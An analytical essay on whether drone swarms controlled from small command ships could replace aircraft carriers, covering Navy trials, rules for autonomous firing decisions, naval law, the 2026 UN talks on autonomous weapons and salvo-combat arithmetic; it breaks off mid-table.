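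The Navy has tested the links in stages. It sent realistic message traffic between USS Abraham Lincoln and a stand-in for the MQ-25, by satellite and over its main tactical network. In October 2025, the control station took command of an actual MQ-25 for the first time, during ground checks. The Navy has also used the system with the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone made by a different company, which suggests that one control room could handle several types of drone.

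The Roosevelt will not get its own drones until at least 2029, when the MQ-25 tanker is due to enter service. Each will be a large, very expensive aircraft controlled by trained operators, whom the Navy calls air vehicle pilots. The Reaper normally has a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. A similar arrangement would work for a handful of tankers but not for 200 drones on a small ship.

NAVAIR's *Navy completes install of first MQ-25 Unmanned Air Warfare Center* describes fitting the room into the Bush as a multi-year effort, spread over several yard periods and scheduled around the ship's deployments. A new ship such as the FF(X) could be built with the space. TWZ thought in 2024 that amphibious assault ships might get similar rooms, which would at least give the Navy more ships that could take over a drone.

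### The sinking of the Simpson

The closest the US Navy has publicly come to testing the whole idea was on 28 September 2025, when the littoral combat ship USS Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one surface drone against the former USS Simpson, a retired frigate, in the Atlantic. According to Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship*, the drones carried out three strikes as part of the live-fire attacks that sank the ship.

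Defense One mistakenly calls the exercise UNITAS 2026. The Navy's photographs date the sinking to 28 September 2025 and name the exercise as UNITAS 2025, as in DVIDS's *USS Arlington (LPD 24) Conducts SINKEX Flight Ops During UNITAS 2025* (2025).

The Simpson was a hulk that could not move away, jam the drones' links or shoot at them, and its position was known. Other forces attacked it too. Photographs from the Arlington show sailors preparing a Hellfire missile for a crewed helicopter, and DVIDS's *UNITAS 2025 SinkX* (2025) shows another Hellfire, on the destroyer Thomas Hudner, meant for the same target. Defense One does not report what the drones hit the ship with or how much of the damage they did, so the sinking provides very little evidence of their striking power.

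A spokesperson for the Fourth Fleet, which ran the exercise, said command was mainly in an operations centre ashore, with some senior staff at sea. The officer who coordinated the robots was also ashore, tracking each one's condition and assigned task. No robotics specialist was aboard the Cooperstown. Contractors handled at least some of the aircraft. DVIDS's *UNITAS 2025 Robotics and Autonomous Systems Hub aboard USS Cooperstown (LCS 23)* (2025) shows a contractor preparing a V-BAT six days before the sinking, and a companion DVIDS photograph shows another about to launch a smaller drone called the Orca.

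The exercise is decent evidence that a small ship can launch a mixed group of drones, but much weaker evidence that it can command one. The Cooperstown could keep its crew small partly because other people were doing the work in an office. That arrangement is efficient in peacetime, but in a war the enemy would try to cut the ship's link to the office.

Flying the drones was difficult even without an enemy. Each aerial drone flew at least once, but a hurricane shortened the exercise. Drone flights also had to fit around gunnery, crewed aircraft, the ship's manoeuvres and other demands on the flight deck, and some ended early because crewed aircraft were near. The commander then paused most drone flights for a few days while engineers investigated suspected interference with communications.

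Shield AI gave a more favorable account, carried by Seapower (2025). The company said its V-BAT provided "consistent" surveillance throughout the exercise and passed video and wide-area search data into a picture that other units could share. It did not mention a pause. Both accounts could be true if the V-BAT kept flying while others did not, but the Navy had less reason to exaggerate.

Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, who commanded the Fourth Fleet, said that the hardest part of the UNITAS 25 exercise was integrating so many robots. The exercise included 19 robotic and autonomous systems (Zona Militar, 2025). According to *UNITAS 25 provides lessons for integrating unmanned systems in hybrid fleet* (Fabey, 2025), Sardiello told reporters that they were hard to detect and that this made it harder to keep crewed craft safe around them. Drones need to be hard for an enemy to detect, but this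 makes collisions with friendly helicopters more likely unless the drones broadcast their positions, which also reveals them to the enemy.

Some of the trials went well. Long-endurance surface drones with acoustic sensors helped hunt a real diesel submarine. A drone from the Cooperstown photographed more than 20 warships sailing close together, giving the Navy unusually good pictures for training its recognition software. The ship also carried a portable data centre, so that software could analyse images at sea instead of sending everything ashore. Delays and the hurricane kept the data centre from processing much of the exercise's data, but a command ship would need this kind of equipment if its drones could send back only a few pictures.

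Drone boats also took part when allied forces sank ships off Hawaii in the summer of 2026. The other weapons used there included at least one LRASM anti-ship missile from a Super Hornet and missiles from warships, helicopters and launchers ashore (Cosentino 2026: *USVs and missiles take center stage at RIMPAC 2026 SINKEX*).

The Navy judged the Cooperstown a success as a drone ship, especially in its advance planning, electrical power and hangar space. For future deployments, it wants better connections to the ship, fuller briefings for the ship's staff and perhaps an officer aboard in charge of the robots.

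## Who or what decides to fire

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack can't do so if an enemy cuts its communications link. Letting it attack without approval avoids that problem, but its software may then choose among ships that nobody has looked at. Aircrew mostly avoid this dilemma because the person who decides is in the aircraft. The Navy's July request doesn't resolve the dilemma for drones because its examples of mission autonomy don't include the decision to fire.

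### One drone under four sets of rules

A navy can require individual approval, in which a person agrees to each attack. Under supervision, the drone may attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. Under advance authorisation, a commander approves a type of target, an area and a period before launch, and the drone attacks any target that fits. A hold-fire rule can give a drone wide authority to attack while it has a communications link and none while it is cut off.

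Suppose a drone loses its link to its command ship, 300 nautical miles away. Ten minutes later, its software identifies a probable enemy frigate, with a ferry a mile away.

| Arrangement | What the drone does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | Keeps watching or flies home | The frigate escapes |
| Supervision | Fires only if its designers treat silence as permission | Nobody can stop a mistake |
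| Advance authorisation | Fires if the ship fits the approved type, area and time | The "frigate" is a freighter, or the missile hits the ferry |
| Hold fire when cut off | Keeps watching or flies home | The enemy can disarm the whole swarm by jamming |

Once the link is lost, the four arrangements lead to only two outcomes. Supervision doesn't add a third, because the supervisor can no longer reach the drone.

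If an attack is authorised in advance, the ferry affects the drone's decision to fire only if the planners anticipated it. They could forbid attacks within three miles of any other large ship, but in a busy strait that might rule out most attacks. An enemy captain could also stay near ferries on purpose. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the three-mile rule would still stop the drone from firing.

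A simple calculation shows how sure the drone ought to be. Let $p$ be the chance that the contact is a warship, $V$ the value of hitting a warship and $H$ the harm of hitting a civilian ship. Firing gains $pV$ on average and costs $(1-p)H$, so it is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{H}{V+H}$$

If the harm is nine times the value, the drone needs to be 90 per cent sure. In the earlier false-alarm examples, the software's flags were right 32 per cent of the time among heavy merchant traffic and 98 per cent where half the ships were warships, so the same software could be acceptable in an invasion zone and reckless in a shipping lane. (The law is stricter than the formula, since no military gain excuses an attack on a ship that the attacker has no good reason to think is a lawful target.)

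### Whether approval means much

Even with a working link, people may not decide carefully. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, among the common objections to software that proposes targets. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones. It also cites a more encouraging study, in which AI help brought military analysts under time pressure closer to experts' estimates, though it helped less when the information was ambiguous.

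People make terrible mistakes without AI too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew took it for an attacking fighter and reported that it was descending, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Supervisors may also be too slow. In the earlier example of one operator with 21 drones, a drone waited 1.6 minutes on average for the operator. A missile at 540 knots flies about 14 nautical miles in that time. If warnings waited in the same queue, a missile fired from closer than that would usually arrive before the supervisor had looked.

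Software can limit a person's approval to one threat and a short time. Borghoff and colleagues simulated two aerial drones and a ground vehicle defending a coastal site against an intruding drone. The software could launch a response only if the threat was confirmed, a person had approved a response to that same threat, and both the confirmation and the approval were still valid. Approvals expired after 15 seconds. In 60 test runs with conflicting evidence, stale evidence or no approval, the software never launched a response.

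An approval to fire that lasts fifteen seconds would suit a ship defending itself, but a drone attacking another ship might need one that lasts ten minutes. A 30-knot warship can move five nautical miles in that time, which could put it beside a ferry.

In the simulation, each vehicle had a safety monitor that could veto dangerous movements. When Borghoff and colleagues relied on the vehicle's control program to obey the veto, and then corrupted that program, the veto prevented no collisions. When a separate program enforced it, the veto prevented all of them. A navy that wanted its drones to hold fire when cut off would have the same reason to keep that rule outside the software that chooses targets.

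A pilot in a nearby crewed fighter could also give the approval. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so with the same equipment, a signal from 30 nautical miles away arrives 100 times stronger than one from 300 and is much harder to jam. This is one of the better arguments for keeping some pilots in the air wing rather than having everyone on a distant ship.

### What navies already leave to machines

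Navies have let weapons choose their own targets for more than a century, within limits.

| Weapon | What it chooses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Which passing ship to explode against | It stays in one place, if it is anchored |
| Homing torpedo | Which noise to follow | It runs for minutes and then stops |
| Anti-ship missile | Which radar echo or heat source to hit | A person chooses where it starts looking |
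| Close-in defence gun | Which incoming object to shoot | It reaches a mile or so, and the crew can switch it off |

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines already dealt with weapons that escape human control. It requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored one to become harmless if it breaks loose, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. A rule that a drone must hold fire when it loses its link applies much the same idea.

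Some later weapons were more like drones. The US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in 1979, waited on the seabed with no link to anyone, listened for a submarine and released a homing torpedo at it.

The limits have sometimes failed. In December 1988 a fighter from USS Constellation fired a Harpoon missile during an exercise near Hawaii. The missile locked on to the Indian merchant ship Jagvivek, which had strayed into the range, and killed a sailor even though its warhead was inert. In a 1996 exercise, the automatic gun of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American attack jet that was towing the gun's target. Both airmen survived. In each case a person started the attack and the machine picked the wrong target, which is the error people fear from drones.

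Warships have automatic guns because a crew doesn't have time to discuss each missile in a salvo. Once a sea-skimming missile comes over the ship's radar horizon, the crew have a little over two minutes if it flies at 540 knots and 40 seconds if it flies at 1,800. Very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship that low and fast, so identifying a target is easier for the gun than for a drone looking for frigates.

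### How a searching swarm differs

The largest difference between these weapons and a searching drone is how many innocent ships each may meet. Suppose a missile's seeker covers a strip ten nautical miles wide over the last ten miles of its flight, or 100 square nautical miles. A drone that searches a 20-mile-wide strip at 125 knots for eight hours covers 20,000. With one merchant ship per 500 square nautical miles, the missile would meet 0.2 on average and the drone 40. This is only a difference of degree, but it gives the drone 200 times as many chances to make the Harpoon's mistake.

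Drones running the same software can also all make the same mistake. If ten pilots judging independently each had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a ferry for a warship, they would almost never all be wrong. Ten drones with the same software might all be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Real crews don't judge independently either, as the Vincennes showed, but a software fault can affect every drone in the fleet at the same time.

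Coordination comes closest to making swarms a different kind of weapon. One drone may detect a ship, a second identify it and a third fire, and the next attack may divide the work differently. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that people may be unable to determine in advance which parts of such a network together make up the autonomous weapon. Lawyers have to review new weapons before use, so they might also have to review unarmed surveillance drones. A commander still sends out the whole swarm, so coordination complicates testing and legal review more than it changes who gave the order.

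### The American directive

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still used the 2023 text as the American definition in November 2026.

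The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by setting an area, a time and a type of target, so a person need not approve every shot, though many people think the directive requires it. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the limits the commander intended, or else stop or signal for more instructions.

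Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vessels or that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Automatic guns on a command ship and its drone boats could therefore be exempt, while a drone that hunted for frigates under advance authorisation would need review. The directive does not cover mines, although Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines fit its definition of an autonomous weapon.

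The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This can include a missile that finds its target after launch, if procedures make it likely that only the selected target will be in front of the seeker. The classification therefore depends partly on how crowded the sea is. A drone that meets 40 merchant ships could hardly qualify unless an operator had already selected the target.

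Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. The wording can matter a great deal. Lundgren and Wood describe an earlier British definition that required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", a requirement strict enough for Britain to deny having any such weapons.

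### What the law of naval warfare asks

The San Remo Manual of 1994, written by lawyers and naval experts, is a widely used summary of the law of naval warfare, but it is not itself a treaty. What an attacker may do depends on the kind of ship.

| At sea | May an attacker fire? | What a drone would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | Yes, outside neutral waters, unless it has surrendered | Its identity and nationality |
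| Enemy merchant ship | Only if it is a military objective, for example because it carries troops or sails with warships | Its cargo, company and behaviour |
| Neutral merchant ship | Only in narrower cases, such as running a blockade and clearly refusing to stop after a warning | Its flag, and whether its crew understood the warning |
| Ferry carrying only civilian passengers | No | Who is aboard |
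| Survivors in lifeboats or in the water | No | That they have left the fight |

Software is most likely to succeed with the first row, since a warship can look different from a merchant ship. A drone can tell little from a neutral freighter's appearance about whether the crew has understood a warning. Navies normally settle such questions by stopping and boarding the ship, which a flying drone can't do.

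A drone programmed not to attack in neutral waters could still do so by mistake, even though the limit seems easy to program. A country's territorial sea normally ends 12 nautical miles from its coast. After 16 hours without satellite signals, the propeller drone in the earlier navigation example could be 16 nautical miles off course, so its software could place it well outside neutral waters when it was inside them.

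An attacker must also take feasible steps to check the target and must call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. In the ferry case, attacking even a correctly identified frigate might be unlawful at that moment. The commander would have to weigh the frigate's military importance against the number of passengers likely to be killed, and no recognition score includes that judgement. Rules written in advance could cover the clearest cases.

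The duties continue after a hit, as the Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked people and requires each side to take all possible measures to search for them and pick them up after a battle. If the first missile in a salvo cripples a ship, later drones may arrive while the crew are climbing into boats. A command ship 300 nautical miles away would need ten hours at 30 knots to reach them. It could radio their position to others, but might reveal its own. Submarines have long had the same difficulty, so this doesn't rule out a drone force, but a carrier group can send a helicopter to lift people from the water.

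### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. On 4 September 2026 its expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement. These include a requirement for human judgement and control and measures to reduce risk. They also include a description of a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention.

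The August draft would have banned the use of such weapons where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. In a working paper submitted to the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) treated this as an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A drone sent to hunt across a shipping lane might fail that standard, while one confined to an area that civilian ships had left might meet it. The group made further changes before it adopted the text. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

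Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the result good enough to start negotiating a treaty. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for negotiations, because members of the existing treaty decide by consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

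For at least the next two years, these talks are unlikely to stop a navy from building a swarm that fires without a person approving each attack. The existing law of war and each country's policy will govern how navies may use such swarms.

### How much more to delegate

The strongest military case for letting drones make more firing decisions is the Hudson Institute's plan for drones off Taiwan that would need no human help beyond the rules of engagement. Jamming their communications could not stop them from firing, and their command ship could avoid transmitting, a large advantage for a small ship that survives by hiding. If a person had to approve each shot, the drones would need either a relay that the enemy might shoot down or a crewed fighter close enough to be in danger.

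Speed is a weaker reason to let machines decide when to attack ships than to let them decide when to fire in defence. Strike aircraft often take an hour or more to reach a warship, which gives a person time to check an image of the target and approve the attack. The exceptions are targets that appear only briefly and drones that have already lost their communications link.

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the laws of war and that it saw no convincing reason for new limits. It accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the humanitarian argument more fully, saying that a machine has no fear and no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information where a frightened crew would shoot. The Vincennes case gives this some support. But waiting helps only if the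 drone can eventually distinguish a warship from a ferry, and recognition software still fails badly on unfamiliar ships.

Austria replied at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control of such weapons. The head of the International Committee of the Red Cross also told the UN Security Council that she opposed any weapon that puts fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Neither principle settles whether a commander who approves an area and a target type six hours ahead has kept enough control. That might reasonably be enough for a sealed-off invasion zone, but it is much harder to defend for open water, where the commander can't know who will sail through.

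The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that fighting could escalate into a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other faster than leaders can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. But drones can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In that case the drone was the target, though, and if an American drone sank a neutral ferry, its lack of a crew would not placate the ferry's owners or their government.

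States disagree about whether existing law settles who is to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in an interview carried by ThePrint that some states see a gap because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. The United States and Russia say existing law is enough. They have a point about states, which remain responsible for their armed forces whatever weapons those forces use. Blaming an individual is harder, because the mistake might lie in the training pictures, the confidence threshold or the area on the chart. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for the actions of a truly autonomous weapon.

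In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, investigators could use records to trace each order sent to a vehicle back to the sensor reports behind it and the person who approved it. After the ferry sank, such records could identify the officer who had authorised attacks in that area. A court would still have to decide whether the authorisation was reasonable with ferries running nearby.

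## Whether a dispersed drone force would survive longer

The main military argument for replacing a carrier with a command ship and drones is that no single attack could destroy the whole force. Whether this is true depends on what has to survive: the individual drones, the command ship, or the force's ability to keep fighting.

The survival of individual drones matters least, because a one-way attack drone destroys itself anyway and a navy can accept losing some reusable ones. But losses of reusable drones compound, so a small change in the loss rate has a large effect over repeated sorties. If one in a hundred fails to return from each sortie, about 90 per cent are left after ten sorties, compared with about 35 per cent if one in ten fails to return.

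The command ship matters more because it carries the people and the drones need it. Hughes (1992) reports in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that in the five big carrier battles of the Second World War, the Americans lost an average of 40 per cent of their aircraft per battle and the Japanese 60 per cent. Many of those aircraft went down with a carrier, ran out of fuel or came back to find no carrier to land on. Reusable drones could be lost in the same ways.

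Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, measured a force's worth by how much ordnance it accurately delivers before the enemy puts it out of action. On that measure, a drone force that loses half its vessels on the first day may be worth more than a carrier that stays afloat but is too far away to attack, provided the lost vessels had already fired their missiles.

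### The case for the carrier

Unlike airfields, carriers move, which makes them hard to hit because reports of their position soon go out of date. Nowak (2017), in *The Aircraft Carrier's Relevancy in Future Conflicts*, recalls that the carrier's supporters similarly argued in the 1950s that forces on land were more exposed to the hydrogen bomb than ships were.

A missile that finds the carrier still has to get past its fighters and escorts, and one hit may not be enough. Hughes estimates that sinking a warship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action. In the wartime damage records that Hughes summarises, heavier ships took more ordnance to disable, but much less than in proportion to their weight. A carrier can also become useless without sinking, since damage to the flight deck can stop its aircraft from flying. Repairs could outlast the war, as the Hoover Institution's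 *The Surface Fleet* says that the United States takes two or three years to repair a destroyer after a collision, and that damaged carriers are even harder to fix quickly.

Carriers have a mixed record in battles against other carriers. In the four carrier battles of 1942, air attacks put 13 of the 23 carriers engaged out of action, and by November each side had only one still operating. By 1944 the carriers were as large a target as before, but American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had made them much harder to reach. Hughes had to add a separate term for this defence to make his equations fit.

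Nowak, a Navy officer, concluded that a carrier using 2017 tactics would probably not survive a war with a near-equal enemy. He still preferred carriers to smaller ships, which he thought would lose far more capability than they saved in money. His example was the amphibious assault ship, whose F-35Bs have a shorter range than a carrier's aircraft, so it would have to sail closer to the enemy's missiles.

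A carrier can also survive by staying away. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Floating Liabilities* argues that Iran's missiles forced two American carriers to stay about 1,100 kilometres (nearly 600 nautical miles) off, a distance equal to most of the F-35C's combat radius. The carriers remained useful, as the Lincoln's thousands of sorties showed, but China's missiles reach more than three times as far. Cockburn's *The age of the aircraft carrier is over* (2026) concludes that missiles and drones have ended the carrier's era.

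Even if a dispersed drone force survived longer, it would also have to do the carrier's work to replace the air wing. Wills points out in *In Defense of Aircraft Carriers and a Navy That Is Not Broken* that in many regions without friendly airfields, naval aircraft are the only way to win control of the air. A drone force that survived but let the enemy control the air would not replace the air wing.

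### The case for spreading out

When a carrier sinks, about 75 aircraft and much of the fleet's striking power go with it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Every Ship a Carrier* proposes putting about ten drones on each vessel. A hundred ships would then carry about a thousand drones, and sinking one ship would remove about 1 per cent of them.

Spreading out also makes each target less valuable. Clark thinks China, Russia or Iran would willingly fire large numbers of $20 million ballistic missiles at a $3 billion destroyer. At that price, 650 missiles cost as much as the Ford, while two cost as much as one of the Navy's new $40 million drone vessels. The enemy could still use cheaper weapons on the small vessels, but it would have to find each of them and tell them apart from fishing boats, freighters and decoys.

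Commanders can take more risks with drone vessels because losing one matters less. The Hoover Institution expects commanders to hesitate before sending expensive warships close to the fighting. They could send some cheap drone vessels forward knowing they might not come back, as navies of the 1930s did with destroyers. This works only while there are more to send. If each enemy attack destroyed four vessels, the 30 the Navy has ordered would be gone after eight attacks.

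### Hughes's salvo model

Hughes developed a simple way to compare a few strong ships with many weak ones. Older models of naval combat treated gunfire as a steady stream that wears down both sides. Missiles arrive in salvos, so Hughes calculated the damage one salvo at a time:

$$\text{ships lost} = \frac{\text{well-aimed missiles} - \text{missiles stopped}}{\text{hits needed per ship}}$$

A well-aimed missile is one that would hit if the defenders did nothing. The number of missiles stopped is the number each ship can stop times the number of ships. "Lost" means out of action, not necessarily sunk. If the formula gives a negative number, no ships are lost, and if it gives more ships than the force has, all are lost.

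Suppose a navy can buy either five strong ships or twenty small ones for the same money. Each strong ship can stop six missiles and takes three hits to disable. Each small ship can stop one missile and takes one hit to disable. The enemy fires 40 well-aimed missiles.

The strong ships stop 30 of the 40 incoming weapons. The other ten hit, and at three hits per ship the force loses 3.3 ships, or 67 per cent of its strength. The small ships stop only 20, and the 20 that hit are enough to destroy all 20 ships.

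But the small ships may be harder to find. If only 24 of the 40 missiles are well aimed, the small ships again stop 20, and four ships are lost.

| Force | Well-aimed missiles | Stopped | Hits | Ships lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strong ships | 40 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Twenty small ships | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Twenty small ships, harder to target | 24 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
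| Five strong ships, equally hard to target | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The twenty ships do better in the third row only because fewer missiles are well aimed. They have to keep that number below about 33 to lose a smaller share than the strong ships lose to 40. The last row shows the best case for carrier supporters, in which the strong ships could also hide well enough to reduce the number to 24 and would lose nothing. Moving, staying silent and using decoys can help a carrier group as well as a drone force, so the comparison depends on how much harder the small ships are to find.

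Hughes included this effect in a fuller version of the model by multiplying the number of missiles fired by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the attacker has located its targets. In the example, that factor falls from 1 to 0.6. He used a similar factor to represent how alert the defenders are. If a surprise attack halved the strong ships' defences, they would stop only 15 of the 40 missiles, and the other 25 would be more than enough to put all five ships out of action.

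Hughes found that numbers were the most consistently valuable attribute a force could have. If one side has twice as many ships, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, twice the defence and twice the toughness for the sides to be equal. This is a strong argument for buying more ships of the same quality, but a weaker one for replacing one big ship with several small ones, because each small ship gives up some quality. In the example, the twenty small ships can take 20 hits in total, compared with 15 for the five strong ships, but they can stop only 20 missiles, compared with 30.

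### What happens after the first salvo

A force's defences shrink as it loses ships. If each enemy salvo includes 24 well-aimed missiles, the twenty small ships are reduced to 16 after one salvo, eight after two and none after three. The five strong ships, facing 40 each time, are all out of action after two. The small ships therefore offer a modest improvement, lasting one salvo longer and forcing the enemy to fire 120 missiles instead of 80. In practice, the last few small ships might survive longer because they are harder to find, or be lost sooner because they have run out of defensive missiles.

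The results can also change abruptly. The strong force loses no ships to 30 well-aimed missiles but loses all of them to 45. Hughes calls this situation unstable and warns that it makes striking first very valuable. In his example, based on the carriers of 1942, each carrier could put about one enemy carrier out of action with one attack. If a force of three carriers attacks a force of two first, it eliminates both without loss. If the two attack first, only one of the three is left to face them. The smaller force then wins because it found the enemy sooner, which again suggests that finding the enemy and staying hidden can matter more than numbers or toughness.

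### Ships that can't defend one another

The formula assumes that any ship can stop a missile heading for another. This is reasonable for warships sailing close together, but not for drone vessels 50 miles apart, because a short-range defensive missile on one can't protect the next.

If ships don't share defences, an enemy can choose a few and overwhelm them. Each small ship in the example stops one missile, so two well-aimed missiles put it out of action. With 24 missiles, the enemy can put twelve small ships out of action, or 60 per cent, compared with four, or 20 per cent, when they share defences. If the five strong ships also fought alone, it would take nine missiles to put each one out of action, so 24 could disable two of them, or 40 per cent. On these numbers, dispersal has to make the small ships harder to target than the strong ones just to make up for their weaker defences.

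Doing this would require the enemy to know where each ship was and control its fire well. Hughes doubted that attackers would manage it often. Even closely spaced ships may not share defences perfectly, because American destroyers and cruisers still have limited ability to pass one another targeting data, according to the Hoover Institution.

A force that hides well enough may need no defences. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier model of ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers on a coast. The launchers had no defences and could take little damage, but they were partly concealed, so the ships had to fire at an area instead of at individual trucks. If each of 40 missiles had a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a launcher, only two would hit on average. This result applies better to drones near a busy coast than to drones in mid-Pacific, because trucks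 can hide in forests and towns, while a vessel on the open ocean has only its small size, other shipping and the weather to conceal it.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

Hughes reports that Thomas Beall, a Navy lieutenant, tested simple equations of this kind on 14 battles from the two world wars. They reproduced the results fairly well when Beall put in what had happened, such as which ships fired, for how long and how accurately. Without that information, Hughes says, no model, however detailed, could have predicted the battles. The formula can therefore show which assumptions matter, but it can't predict who would win a war in the Pacific.

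Its figures for defence are also old. Wills (2022) traces them largely to a study of missile attacks between 1967 and 1991, many of them on small or unprepared ships. He found only four later incidents to add. In one, off Yemen in 2016, two alert American destroyers defeated the missiles fired at them. Wills suggests loading a retired cruiser with automated defences and firing missiles at it to see how many get through. If modern ships can stop far more missiles than the older data imply, the strong ships in the example should do better.

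The formula also leaves out submarines and mines. Hughes thought this made it undervalue tough ships, because the ability to take damage helps against every weapon and doesn't depend on good tactics. A large warship may survive a torpedo that would almost certainly destroy a small drone vessel. But a submarine carries only a few dozen torpedoes, and its captain might not want to reveal its position by sinking a $40 million boat.

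### The command ship and other weak points

The arithmetic above counts all the small ships equally, but the drones may depend on one of them for command. If four ships in a group of twenty are lost at random, the command ship has a 20 per cent chance of being among them. If two ships can each command the whole force, the chance of losing both is about 3 per cent. A spare command ship is therefore worth far more than one extra drone vessel, if it has the people, codes and radios to take over.

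An enemy would try to pick out the command ship, which is likely to be the largest vessel in the group and may give itself away by transmitting orders. Carrying drones doesn't make a ship hard to sink, and Iran has already lost its drone carrier, the Shahid Bagheri. One study that Hughes summarises used his model to examine a lone frigate escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf. The frigate was in danger from even modest numbers of small missile boats, unless its helicopters found them first and it attacked effectively.

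Clark is more optimistic about his corvette, which he believes could survive realistic missile attacks with a reloadable short-range defence system. The Hoover Institution argues that future warships should either have very long-range missiles and strong air defences or be very small and very cheap. A frigate full of drone operators could easily meet neither description. It may be safest to keep the frigate well behind its drones, which is also how a carrier survives, but the drones would then need a long range.

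Spreading vessels out does not protect them from a fault in the software or communications they share, which could stop all of them at once. A Starlink outage off California stopped two dozen drone vessels this way. A navy could use different software and radios on different vessels, but it would then need more testing and more kinds of spare parts. Carriers also rely on common software, but their crews can switch to backups or work by hand.

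Supply ships may be the easiest target. The Hoover Institution warns that a dispersed fleet needs fuel and ammunition delivered to more places over a wider area, and that supply craft become more vulnerable the farther they travel. If twenty vessels each had to refuel every ten days, the fleet would need an average of two refuelings a day, each bringing a large, slow ship close to a vessel that was trying to hide. An enemy could ignore the drones and sink the tankers. Carriers also depend on tankers, but a single delivery can restock a whole air wing.

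Rearming at sea would keep drone vessels out of port, where an enemy could easily find them. The US Navy first transferred missiles into a warship's vertical launch tubes at sea in October 2024, using 1990s prototype equipment. The Hoover Institution expects the Navy to need several more years before it can do this on a large scale.

### Cheap defences against drones

Much of the case for drones assumes that shooting them down costs more than building them. That was often true when warships fired million-dollar missiles at Shaheds, but it is changing. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, report that a $15,000 interceptor drone called the Surveyor has brought down thousands of Gerans, the Russian version of the Shahed. Laser-guided rockets that can also hit drones cost $15,000 to $20,000. Most estimates of a Shahed's cost are higher than either figure.

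If cheap interceptors cut the share of one-way drones that get through from one in five to one in twenty, each hit would take twenty drones instead of five and cost four times as much. For a small ship, the number of drones might be a bigger problem than the cost. The Surveyor interceptor has a top speed of about 175 miles an hour, so it threatens propeller drones but not jets or missiles.

Lasers and high-powered microwaves could be cheaper still, because they can keep firing as long as the ship has electricity. The Hoover Institution notes that they are immature, work poorly in rain and fog, and need more power than some warships can generate. If they mature, they will give large ships an advantage, since small ones are unlikely to have enough power.

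In the late nineteenth century, French naval thinkers hoped that swarms of cheap torpedo boats would make Britain's battleships useless. Britain responded with the torpedo boat destroyer, a larger, faster ship built to hunt the boats, and battleships lasted for decades more. An essay from the Hoover Institution uses this history to argue that large ships can absorb new weapons and become stronger. It concedes that the torpedo did eventually make the battleship obsolete, once aircraft could carry it. Drones could follow the same course, with cheap ones failing against prepared defences and longer-ranged ones succeeding later. A command ship should probably use cheap interceptors too.

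### What wargames and models have tested

None of the three main studies compared a carrier with a drone force built to replace it.

| Study | Scenario and method | Main result | Role of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | Invasion of Taiwan in 2026; one wargame, played 24 times | The invasion usually fails, but the US loses two carriers | Not a replacement for carriers |
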